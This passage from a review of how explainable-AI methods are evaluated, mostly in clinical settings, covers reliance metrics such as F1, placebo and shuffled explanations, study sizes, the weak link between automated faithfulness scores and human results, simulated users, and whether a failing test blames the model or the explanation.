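F1 improves on the simple share because it is highest for the user with perfect judgement, while the simple share is highest for the user who trusts everything. The most suspicious user trusts one prediction instead of none because precision would otherwise be zero divided by zero.

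Still, 0.67 is a generous score for someone who exercises no judgement at all, and it rises with the accuracy of the model. If the model is right in a share a of cases, a user who trusts everything has a precision of a and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

With a = 0.5, this gives 0.67. The paper's second example uses a real model that sorted red blood cells by shape and was right in 757 of 809 cases, or 93.6%. Trusting every prediction from that model scores 0.97, close to perfect. The paper acknowledges that the score hides over-trust when the model is accurate, and calls for new summary scores that capture it better.

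This makes a fixed pass mark for F1 risky. With a mark of 0.9, users who accept everything would pass whenever the model's accuracy, a, was above 82%. Löfström and colleagues looked for an accepted threshold for appropriate trust in 15 literature surveys and found none. An evaluator who uses F1 should at least compare it with 2a / (1 + a), the score those users would get.

F1 can even rank a careless user above a careful one. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a careful user rejects all 10 wrong predictions along with 10 of the right ones. That user's F1 is 0.941, while a user who trusts every prediction scores 0.947. This happens because neither precision nor recall includes UF, the number of wrong predictions the user rejected.

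Reporting two rates avoids the problem: the share of right predictions that people accept, TT / (TT + UT), and the share of wrong predictions that they reject, UF / (UF + TF). The careful user gets 89% and 100%, and the user with blanket trust gets 100% and 0%. If a person's trust is unrelated to whether the model is right, the two rates average about 50%, whatever the model's accuracy.

No summary of these four counts can show what the explanation contributed. An expert could score well by comparing each prediction with their own diagnosis and ignoring the heatmap. Participants, such as the two radiologists in the paper's pilot study, also accept or reject the prediction and the explanation as a pair, so a rejection doesn't show which of the two they objected to. Separating the effects requires a study with suitable comparison groups.

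### Comparison groups and deliberate errors

The most important comparison is between the prediction alone and the prediction with its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. Comparing only the first and last conditions would show a gain of 6 percentage points, but the prediction alone accounted for 5.2 of these, and the remaining 0.8 was not statistically significant.

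The same comparison works for written explanations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 physicians assessed radiology cases. Of these, 24 received no advice, 24 received a language model's standard output, 30 received a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could account for the findings), and 23 received step-by-step reasoning. Comparing the last two groups with the standard-output group can isolate the effect of the explanation, provided that the advice is equally accurate in each format.

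The study also needs enough wrong predictions. Someone who reviews 20 cases from a model with 90% accuracy will see about two errors, too few to estimate how often that person catches them. Researchers can include extra errors on purpose. Buçinca and colleagues simulated an AI that was wrong in 6 of 24 cases, and they placed the errors at the same points in the sequence for everyone so that differences in timing couldn't distort the results. However, people who see a system fail more often than it would in practice may become unusually suspicious.

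A doctor who accepts a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone, so acceptance doesn't always indicate over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a design that can account for this. Physicians interview a simulated patient by voice, with or without suggestions from an AI assistant, and the researchers track how often their diagnoses match the assistant's wrong suggestions. If physicians reach the same wrong diagnosis in 10% of cases without the assistant and 30% with it, only the difference of 20 percentage points can be attributed to the assistant.

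### Placebo and shuffled explanations

An evaluator can use a placebo explanation as the control to tell whether people respond to an explanation's content or simply to being given a reason. If the real explanation works no better than the placebo, its content probably isn't helping.

Researchers can also give people faulty explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians made decisions about insulin doses without AI, then with a model's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled which contribution belonged to which feature in the explanation, without telling the clinicians.

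A placebo explanation is a better control than a shuffled one for measuring a benefit, because it is less likely to mislead. If clinicians do better with the real explanation than with a shuffled one, the real one may have helped them or the shuffled one may have misled them. Shuffled explanations are better for testing whether people notice that something is wrong.

The insulin study makes unfaithful explanations easier to notice than they might be in practice. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation, so a clinician could detect them from medical knowledge alone. This tests plausibility, and success would not show that clinicians can also detect unfaithful explanations that make medical sense.

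### Participants, numbers and timing

Small studies can't detect the effects that explanations are likely to have. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 900 judgements per condition by a standard formula, or 36 doctors reading 25 scans each. The formula assumes that all judgements are independent, but those by the same doctor are not, which raises the number needed. Having each doctor work under both conditions can lower it again. Most of the clinician studies that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed were much smaller than this.

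Only judgements about wrong predictions measure over-reliance. If the model is right 80% of the time, just 180 of the 900 judgements are about errors, which is another reason to add errors on purpose.

Participants also need the knowledge the real task requires. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions. They excluded another 19 because the AI was simulated, reasoning that a simulation can leave out the limitations of real models and explanation methods. A simulated AI gives researchers full control over its errors, so it suits questions about how people respond to explanations in general, but it can't show whether a particular explanation method is ready for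 use.

Trust changes with experience, so a single questionnaire at the end of a study can be misleading. The 2026 paper on the trust measure cites an experiment in which any sign of incompetence reduced people's trust in an automated system, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Two people who see the same cases in a different order might therefore give different final ratings. Measuring trust after each block of cases would show these changes.

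In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) took repeated measurements from 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, in blocks of 10. They started without help, then received the model's suggestion, then its probabilities, then a marked tumour location, and finally a location with areas of high and low confidence. They rated their trust in each suggestion and completed a survey after each block.

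Because the order was fixed, the clinicians were more practised and more tired each time they saw a new form of explanation. If trust rose in the fourth block, it might have been because of the marked location or because the clinicians had got used to the system. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem by showing half of their participants one type of explanation first and the other half the other type first.

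### Whether people notice a bad explanation

Several experiments suggest that measuring people's trust is a poor way to detect bad explanations. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received placebos, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten received real explanations of how the app used her details to calculate calories and nutrients.

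| Group | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebo | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real explanation | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Almost everyone who received a placebo trusted the algorithm, and the difference from the group without explanations would be unlikely to arise by chance. The salad results are less clear, because even if the placebo had no effect, the four salad choosers among the 20 people in these two groups would all fall into the same group about 9% of the time. Both kinds of explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result, which may have persuaded people. With ten people per group, the study is too small to establish that placebos work as well as real explanations.

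The table also shows why trust and reliance need separate measures. All ten people with real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, but only four followed its recommendation. Five of the other six said that the salad's advantage was too small to justify ignoring their mother's taste, which is a sensible reason to override a system they trusted.

Empty or false explanations don't always increase reliance. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer participants followed the AI in the group that received plausible but unfaithful explanations than in the group that received none. Participants tended to follow their own intuition. People have opinions about pop songs but may have none about how an app calculates calories, which could explain why the result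 differed from the nutrition study.

People seem to judge a system by whether its explanations make sense to them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) describe an image classification experiment in which participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations were less meaningful to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. A human trust study may therefore partly measure plausibility again, and a faithful explanation of an unusual but accurate model could fail it.

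Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias. An evaluator who chose the explanation method with the highest trust score would have chosen the one that concealed the bias.

Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues show that ratings can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Participants saw photographs of meals and an AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One type of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four meals it had classed as similar. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could discover the error by comparing the photographs.

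In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a form of forward simulation. They trusted and preferred the similar meals. In the second, more realistic task, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. This time they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, even though they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forward simulation makes people pay attention to the AI and its explanation, while people making a decision can choose how much attention to give them. This is a reason not to use an easy simulation task as the only human test. But the participants were online workers judging food, and the AI was simulated, so the preference for ingredient lists may not carry over to clinicians and heatmaps.

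Clinicians can also place too much weight on signs of certainty. In the breast ultrasound study, Rezaeian and colleagues found that high confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. Researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have judged the high scores a success. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and made clinicians take longer.

The largest of these experiments with clinicians tested whether explanations protect them from a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions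 with explanations and 231 to predictions without them, according to the magazine The Hospitalist.

Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. The experiment used written cases in a survey, so the harm could be smaller in a hospital, where doctors can order more tests or ask a colleague. Explanations other than those tested might also expose a bias more clearly. But a study that included only the standard model would have recorded the improvement and missed the harm from the biased one.

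## Whether automated scores predict human results

Researchers who filter explanation methods by automated metrics first assume that methods with good scores also tend to do well with people. Testing this requires evaluating the same explanations with both automated metrics and human studies. Few researchers have done so, and most of them found a weak relationship or none.

### Counterfactuals rated by people

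In the most direct test, Liedeker and colleagues showed 85 counterfactual explanations to 167 online participants. Thirty explained predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, 30 explained predictions of a person's obesity level and 25 explained diagnoses of heart disease. Each participant rated 12 explanations, and about 24 participants rated each one. They used a four-point scale to rate whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

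They compared this score with seven automated metrics. Four are commonly used, namely sparsity, proximity, distance to the nearest training examples and the oracle score. Diversity measures how independent the changed features are, and completeness measures how much of the model's feature importance those features account for. The seventh, the trust score, measures how reliable a prediction is by comparing distances in the training data, not how much people trust it. If the model calls an altered mushroom edible, and the mushroom lies 2 units from the nearest edible examples and 3 units from the nearest poisonous ones, its trust score is 3 / 2 = 1.5.

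Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with perceived quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). It accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.49. The other six correlations were all smaller than 0.1.

The separate datasets gave conflicting results.

| Dataset | Metrics that correlated with ratings | Correlations |
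|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, distance to training examples, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None significantly | Weak, with mixed signs |

Diversity had a negative correlation for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity. An evaluator who used the mushroom result to decide whether people prefer more or less diversity would make the wrong choice for obesity.

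It is unclear whether higher reported ratings are better or worse. On the rating scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", so low numbers were good, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing them. They interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if they reversed the scale. If they didn't, people preferred larger changes and gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores. The results conflict between datasets in either case.

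Combining metrics didn't help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five kinds of statistical model and tested each model on explanations that weren't used to fit it. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average rating. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five, so the predictions were usually worse than guessing the average. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, one combination of three metrics reached an R² of 0.33, and adding more metrics lowered it. But 0.33 was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so luck may account for much of it.

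The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Within a dataset, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues consider this sufficient, because a metric that could replace human judgement would correlate strongly with it. That is a fair standard for replacing a human study, but a metric used only to filter methods beforehand can be useful with a much weaker correlation. Noise in the ratings also lowers the measured correlation, and individual participants agreed little with one another. If half of the variation in the average ratings were noise, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.3.

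The participants were lay people who rated explanations without using them to make a decision, so the study measured perceived quality, not trust or reliance. They also seem to have seen only valid counterfactuals, so the results don't count against the most basic filter, which rejects counterfactuals that don't change the model's output.

### Earlier comparisons with images and text

Studies of heatmaps had already found that automated scores were only weakly related to human results. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

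The researchers scored the heatmaps with three common metrics, all based on overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlation between these scores and users' accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs. It ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second method, Extremal Perturbation, on both sets of photographs.

Overlap with a human-drawn box measures plausibility, so these results don't show whether faithfulness predicts how well people perform. They also cover only one half of appropriate reliance, accepting correct labels. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the correlations on photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, where a user's accuracy is the share of labels they accept. A well-placed heatmap might still help people catch the classifier's errors, or make them miss more.

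The table shows users' average accuracy on the full mix of photographs, two-thirds of which had a wrong label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

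On everyday photographs, showing people similar photographs helped them significantly more than Grad-CAM did. Heatmap metrics could not have predicted this because they cannot score a set of photographs. On dog breeds, similar photographs made people significantly less accurate than no explanation. Human results may not carry over to a new task, so an automated score that ignores the task probably won't either.

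Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested faithfulness in experiments with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps, so a heatmap couldn't reveal the answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues defined a method's usefulness as the accuracy of people who trained with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without any.

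There were three tasks. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by relying on the background. In the second, a classifier separated two plant families by their leaves, which lay people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

| Heatmap method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
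| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Colin and colleagues compared these figures with each method's deletion score and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. In the husky and leaf tasks, where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this metric. This matters more than a mismatch with ratings, because a faithful explanation should help people predict the model's behavior. However, each task had only six methods, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The deletion score may also be a poor measure of faithfulness, since it depends on what replaces the erased pixels.

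No method helped with the foxes. The best predictor of this failure was another automated measure, how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears shows which region the classifier used, but not whether it responded to the ears' shape or their width. An evaluator could calculate this similarity before a human study and drop heatmaps altogether if it is high. However, this pattern is based on only three tasks and needs more testing.

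Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), chose the heatmap method SmoothGrad from 16 candidates because it did best on an automated test of faithfulness, then tested it with 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours. The surgeons gained from the model's predictions but not measurably from its heatmaps. After seeing the heatmaps, they changed only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps didn't give reasons or describe clinical features that would help a doctor spot a wrong prediction.

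The heatmaps didn't raise trust noticeably either. On a scale from 0 to 10, the surgeons' average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw the model's accuracy figures, and was 6.6 after they used the predictions and heatmaps. The top method in the first stage therefore achieved little in the second. But the surgeons never saw the other 15 methods, which might have done worse, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting the top method was a mistake.

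In *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024), 42 people judged four ways of explaining a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Two of them, logistic regression and a decision tree, imitate the whole model. The other two are LIME, which scores the words in one review, and Anchors, which gives a rule that covers similar reviews. Participants rated their satisfaction with each explanation and chose the one they trusted most.

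| Method | Automated score | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Votes for most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Agreement with the model: 0.99 | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Agreement with the model: 0.76 | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Rules correct: 0.65 | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Faithfulness correlation: 0.92 | 2.55 | 2 |

Only logistic regression and the decision tree share a metric, and people preferred the one that scored better on it. LIME had a high faithfulness score, but participants had little trust in it. They trusted Anchors least, yet Cesarini and colleagues judged it the most useful because it saved people the most time in classifying reviews. An automated score that predicted trust in this study would therefore not have predicted usefulness. Participants explained their votes partly by whether the words sounded right for a film review, which suggests that they were judging plausibility.

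### What a weak correlation does to a filter

Suppose an evaluator has ten methods and sends only the one with the best automated score to a human study. If automated scores and human results are jointly normal with correlation r, the chosen method's expected human result is 1.54r standard deviations above average. The highest of ten randomly drawn automated scores is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the expected lead in human results is r times that.

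| Correlation r | Expected human result of the chosen method | Chance that the better-scoring of two methods is better with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.307 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.54 | 100% |

At r = 0.307, the chosen method is expected to be better than a random pick, but it still has about a 31% chance of being below average. The evaluator would do much better by sending the top three methods to the human stage and keeping the one that does best there. If the human study measures quality perfectly, the expected result is about 1.1 standard deviations above average. Testing three random methods the same way would give 0.85, so most of the gain comes from the human study.

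These figures are only an illustration, because the correlation of 0.307 is across individual explanations from a single method, while a filter compares methods. Averaging each method's scores over many explanations would remove some noise and could strengthen the correlation. But the correlation across methods could also be quite different, as the possibly negative one for heatmaps suggests.

A weak filter can still be worth using. Suppose 5 of 20 methods are useful, and a filter passes 80% of the useful methods and 40% of the useless ones. It sends 10 methods to the human stage, 4 of them useful. The evaluator runs half as many human studies and loses one useful method.

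A correlation of 0.307 would give a weaker filter than this. If the useful methods are the top quarter by human results and the filter passes the better-scoring half, it would pass about 66% of the useful methods and 45% of the others.

| Filter | Human studies | Useful methods found | Studies per useful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Passes 80% of useful and 40% of useless | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
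| Correlation of 0.307 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Random half | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The value of the filter also depends on what the evaluator needs. An evaluator who wants one useful method and studies the candidates in random order will need an average of 3.5 human studies without a filter and 2.2 with the 80% and 40% filter. One who can run only four human studies has a 72% chance of finding a useful method without the filter and a 93% chance with it. The filter is riskier for an evaluator who wants the best available method, because it may reject that method.

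An automated filter does harm when useful methods pass less often than useless ones, and an evaluator who studies only the methods that pass will never notice. One safeguard is to include a few rejected methods in the human study. If they do as well as the methods that passed, the filter isn't working.

### Whether faithfulness should predict approval

Defenders of faithfulness metrics can reply that the metrics are meant to reject convincing but unfaithful explanations, not to predict what people like. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that researchers often confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its usefulness, and that each needs its own evaluation. On this view, a weak correlation between faithfulness scores and human approval is unsurprising.

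This reply is sound as far as approval goes, but it changes the purpose of the filter. The automated stage now enforces a separate requirement, that an explanation must not mislead people about the model, instead of forecasting which methods will succeed with people. An evaluator who accepts this can't also claim that the filter avoids human studies of methods that would have failed them, since some of the rejected methods would have passed.

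The case for using automated metrics first depends on whether they detect unfaithfulness, which nobody has established for neural networks. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends that researchers not claim faithfulness until someone solves this problem, but that they still consider it when developing and evaluating methods.

The reply also doesn't address some of the evidence. Researchers use sparsity and proximity to estimate the quality of a counterfactual, not its faithfulness, so their weak correlations with ratings do count against them. The same is true of overlap with human-drawn boxes, which is meant to represent human judgement. Participants in the husky and leaf experiments were predicting the classifier's output rather than expressing approval, and a faithful explanation should make the output easier to predict.

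Colin and colleagues suggest why automated faithfulness scores might not predict human results. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could read it. A useful explanation has to be both faithful and simple enough to understand, so once a method is faithful enough, further gains in faithfulness may add little to its usefulness. If that is right, an evaluator should use a faithfulness metric to reject clearly unfaithful methods and not to pick a single winner, as the neurosurgery researchers did.

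### Simulated users

A simulated user can serve as a stage between the metrics and the human study. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, in which a machine-learning model, the agent, does the task planned for the human participants. The evaluator collects many examples, each containing what a participant would see and the correct answer, then trains the agent on some and tests it on the rest. The evaluator trains a separate agent for each explanation method and one for a condition without explanations. If the agent is more accurate with a certain method, that method's explanations contain information relevant to the task.

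Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, saying whether the output would rise if a given feature rose, and detecting whether the training data contained an error that replaced some people's real ages with the average age. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study, and the other two tasks had 20 participants per condition. The GAM in the table is a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature.

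| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
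| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

When agents did much better with one explanation method than another, people did too. LIME, for example, was far ahead on the second task and well behind SHAP and the GAM on the third. This is the closest agreement between an automated test and human results in any of these comparisons, probably because the agent does the same task as the people. A deletion score doesn't depend on the task, so it couldn't have predicted that LIME would come first on one task and third on another.

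Small differences in the agents' performance didn't appear in people's results. On the second task, the agents did slightly better with SHAP than with the GAM, and slightly better with the GAM than with no explanation. People's results were in the opposite order, although the differences weren't statistically significant. Chen and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to act only on significant differences between agents.

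Testing with an agent can show that an explanation contains the right information, but not that people will find it. In the first two tasks, the agents in the table learned from 1,000 examples, while Chen and colleagues' human participants had 15 practice questions. Rong and colleagues agree that simulations can't yet replace people, partly because they leave out cognitive biases. An agent would also quickly learn to exploit an explanation that gives the answer away, so a simulation can't replace a faithfulness test either, and Chen and colleagues recommend choosing methods that are also faithful and stable.

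*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compares SimEvals with an earlier user study on detecting fraud. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This is weak evidence that SimEvals predict human results, because a user study too small to detect a difference would find none even if one existed.

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants, since the models can both do tasks and fill in questionnaires. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a published study that compared counterfactual with causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched people varied with the model, its memory and the randomness of its answers. Because the study was already published, the models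 may have seen its results in training, which would make the test easier.

Other comparisons are less encouraging. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people on a task unrelated to explanations. They found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people accurately. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Newer models may simulate people better, but an evaluator would have to test whether they do.

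It is especially doubtful that a language model can simulate trust. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) describes five statements for judges to rate, including "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process." A language model can rate this statement, but it isn't treating a patient and loses nothing if the explanation is wrong. The paper also measures how accurately judges complete the task, which makes more sense for a simulated participant.

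Researchers can also train a model on human ratings. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) describes PASTA, which learned from people's ratings of explanations for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and objectivity. Its scores may predict how people would rate a new explanation of a similar kind. But people can't see whether an explanation is faithful, so the system can learn only what looks faithful to them.

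In interviews for *ExCritique* (2026), all nine participants from industry and research said that automated judges and metrics were becoming a popular way to measure explanation quality. They also found the scores hard to interpret and verify, and one said, "The most important issue is making sense of the score." Schröder and colleagues recommend validating a language model against human responses for every new application. An evaluator who follows this advice has to run at least a small human study before using simulated participants. That study reduces the savings but shows how far to trust the simulation.

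## Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method

When an explanation does badly on a test, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether to repair the explanation method or the model. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. He sorts the tests into five families and argues that four of them have this problem: robustness tests (deletion and stability), comparison with the rule that generated synthetic data, randomisation of the model, and human studies. The exception is comparison with a simple model whose reasoning a researcher can read directly.

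The problem is real in all four families. But Akhavan Rahnama usually identifies the model as the hidden cause, and in several of his cases the test is at least as likely to be at fault.

### An unreliable answer to an erased image

One of Akhavan Rahnama's examples is a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, which a neural network labels correctly. Suppose LIME gives most of the importance to the bird's body. The evaluator checks this by erasing the body and running the network again. The network still predicts a bird, so the deletion test counts against LIME. Akhavan Rahnama argues that LIME was right, and that the evaluator should blame the network for its wrong prediction on the erased picture.

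The photograph doesn't show whether the network or LIME is at fault. The network may have recognised the outline of the hole. It may treat the background as evidence of a bird, in which case LIME overstated the importance of the body. Or the body and the background may each be enough for the network to identify a bird. LIME also computes its scores from the network's outputs on partly erased copies of the photograph, so its explanation is doubtful if those outputs are unreliable.

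A network that recognises birds well may still give a strange answer when the bird's body is cut out of the photograph. The evaluator can fill the hole in several ways, such as with a blur, a plain colour and a patch from another photograph. If the prediction stays the same with only one fill, that fill is probably the cause. If it stays the same with all of them, the network probably doesn't rely on the body. The evaluator should also record the probability of the original label, because a fall from 95% to 30% for "indigo bunting" is a large effect even if the top answer is still some kind of bird.

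A flawed test can cause more of the low scores than the explanation method does. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes an explainer model trained to say what a language model's internal features respond to. A second language model judged each description against a reference label, also written by a language model. When the researchers reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they found that only about 27% were clear errors by the explainer. Poor reference labels accounted for 43.5%, mistakes by the judge for 11%, and features that activate too rarely to describe well for 18%.

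### A perfect explanation that looks unstable

Stability tests have a similar weakness. Akhavan Rahnama considers an input close to a model's decision boundary. Slightly altered copies of it fall on both sides of the boundary, so the model's output changes sharply and the explanation may change with it. If it does, the evaluator blames the explanation method for a change that came from the model.

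A model with one input shows how strong this effect can be. Let f(x) = kx², and let the explanation be the exact gradient, 2kx, which is how fast the output changes at x. For each unit of change in the input, the explanation changes by 2k, which is 1 when k = 0.5 and 100 when k = 50. If the highest passing value were 10, the same exact method would pass on the gently curved model and fail on the sharply curved one.

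Checking that the model's output stayed the same doesn't rule out this cause. With k = 50, the inputs −0.1 and 0.1 both give an output of 0.5, but the gradient is −10 at the first and 10 at the second, so the correct explanation reverses its sign. This could also explain why the mammogram heatmaps changed in the test by Lago and colleagues.

The benchmark *XAI-Units* measured the stability of the same explanation methods on two networks for the same data, one with weights set by hand and one with trained weights. Gradient times input scored 1.9 on the handcrafted network and 96.6 on the trained one, where lower is better. One version of LIME scored 2.8 on both. An evaluator who saw only the 96.6 might have rejected gradient times input as unstable in general.

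In the one-input example, the evaluator knows how much change to expect. If k = 50 and a method's explanation changes at a rate of 250, the model accounts for 100 of that and the method for the other 150. For a neural network, an evaluator can measure how fast the network's gradient changes over the same small steps, but this is a fair baseline only for methods meant to approximate the gradient.

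Akhavan Rahnama goes too far in saying that the model is at fault in such cases. A sharp boundary may be correct, for example if a treatment guideline has a strict cut-off at a certain blood pressure. The model and the explanation can then both be right, and the stability score is low because the boundary is sharp.

### A reference from the data or from the model

A researcher who generates synthetic data knows the rule behind it and can use that rule as the reference explanation. But the model may have learned a different rule. Suppose the data follow 2a − b and the trained model learned only 2a. For a = 1 and b = 3, the correct value is −1, but the model outputs 2.

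| Explanation (contributions of a and b) | Sum | Distance from the data's rule | Distance from the model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, −3) | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The explanation (2, 0) is correct because the model ignores the second feature. The explanation (2, −3) wrongly gives that feature a contribution of −3, but it scores higher in a test against the data because it matches them. Akhavan Rahnama also uses data that follow 2a − b, but his model had learned both features, so his example understates the problem.

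Real images have the same ambiguity. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. An outline of the bird can't serve as the reference explanation, because the model may rely on the trees.

An evaluator can often collect good evidence of what a model has learned, although Akhavan Rahnama objects that it is difficult to prove. In the example, changing b from 3 to 0 leaves the output at 2, which shows that b didn't contribute. The model's errors would also suggest that it doesn't use b, since it is wrong whenever b isn't zero.

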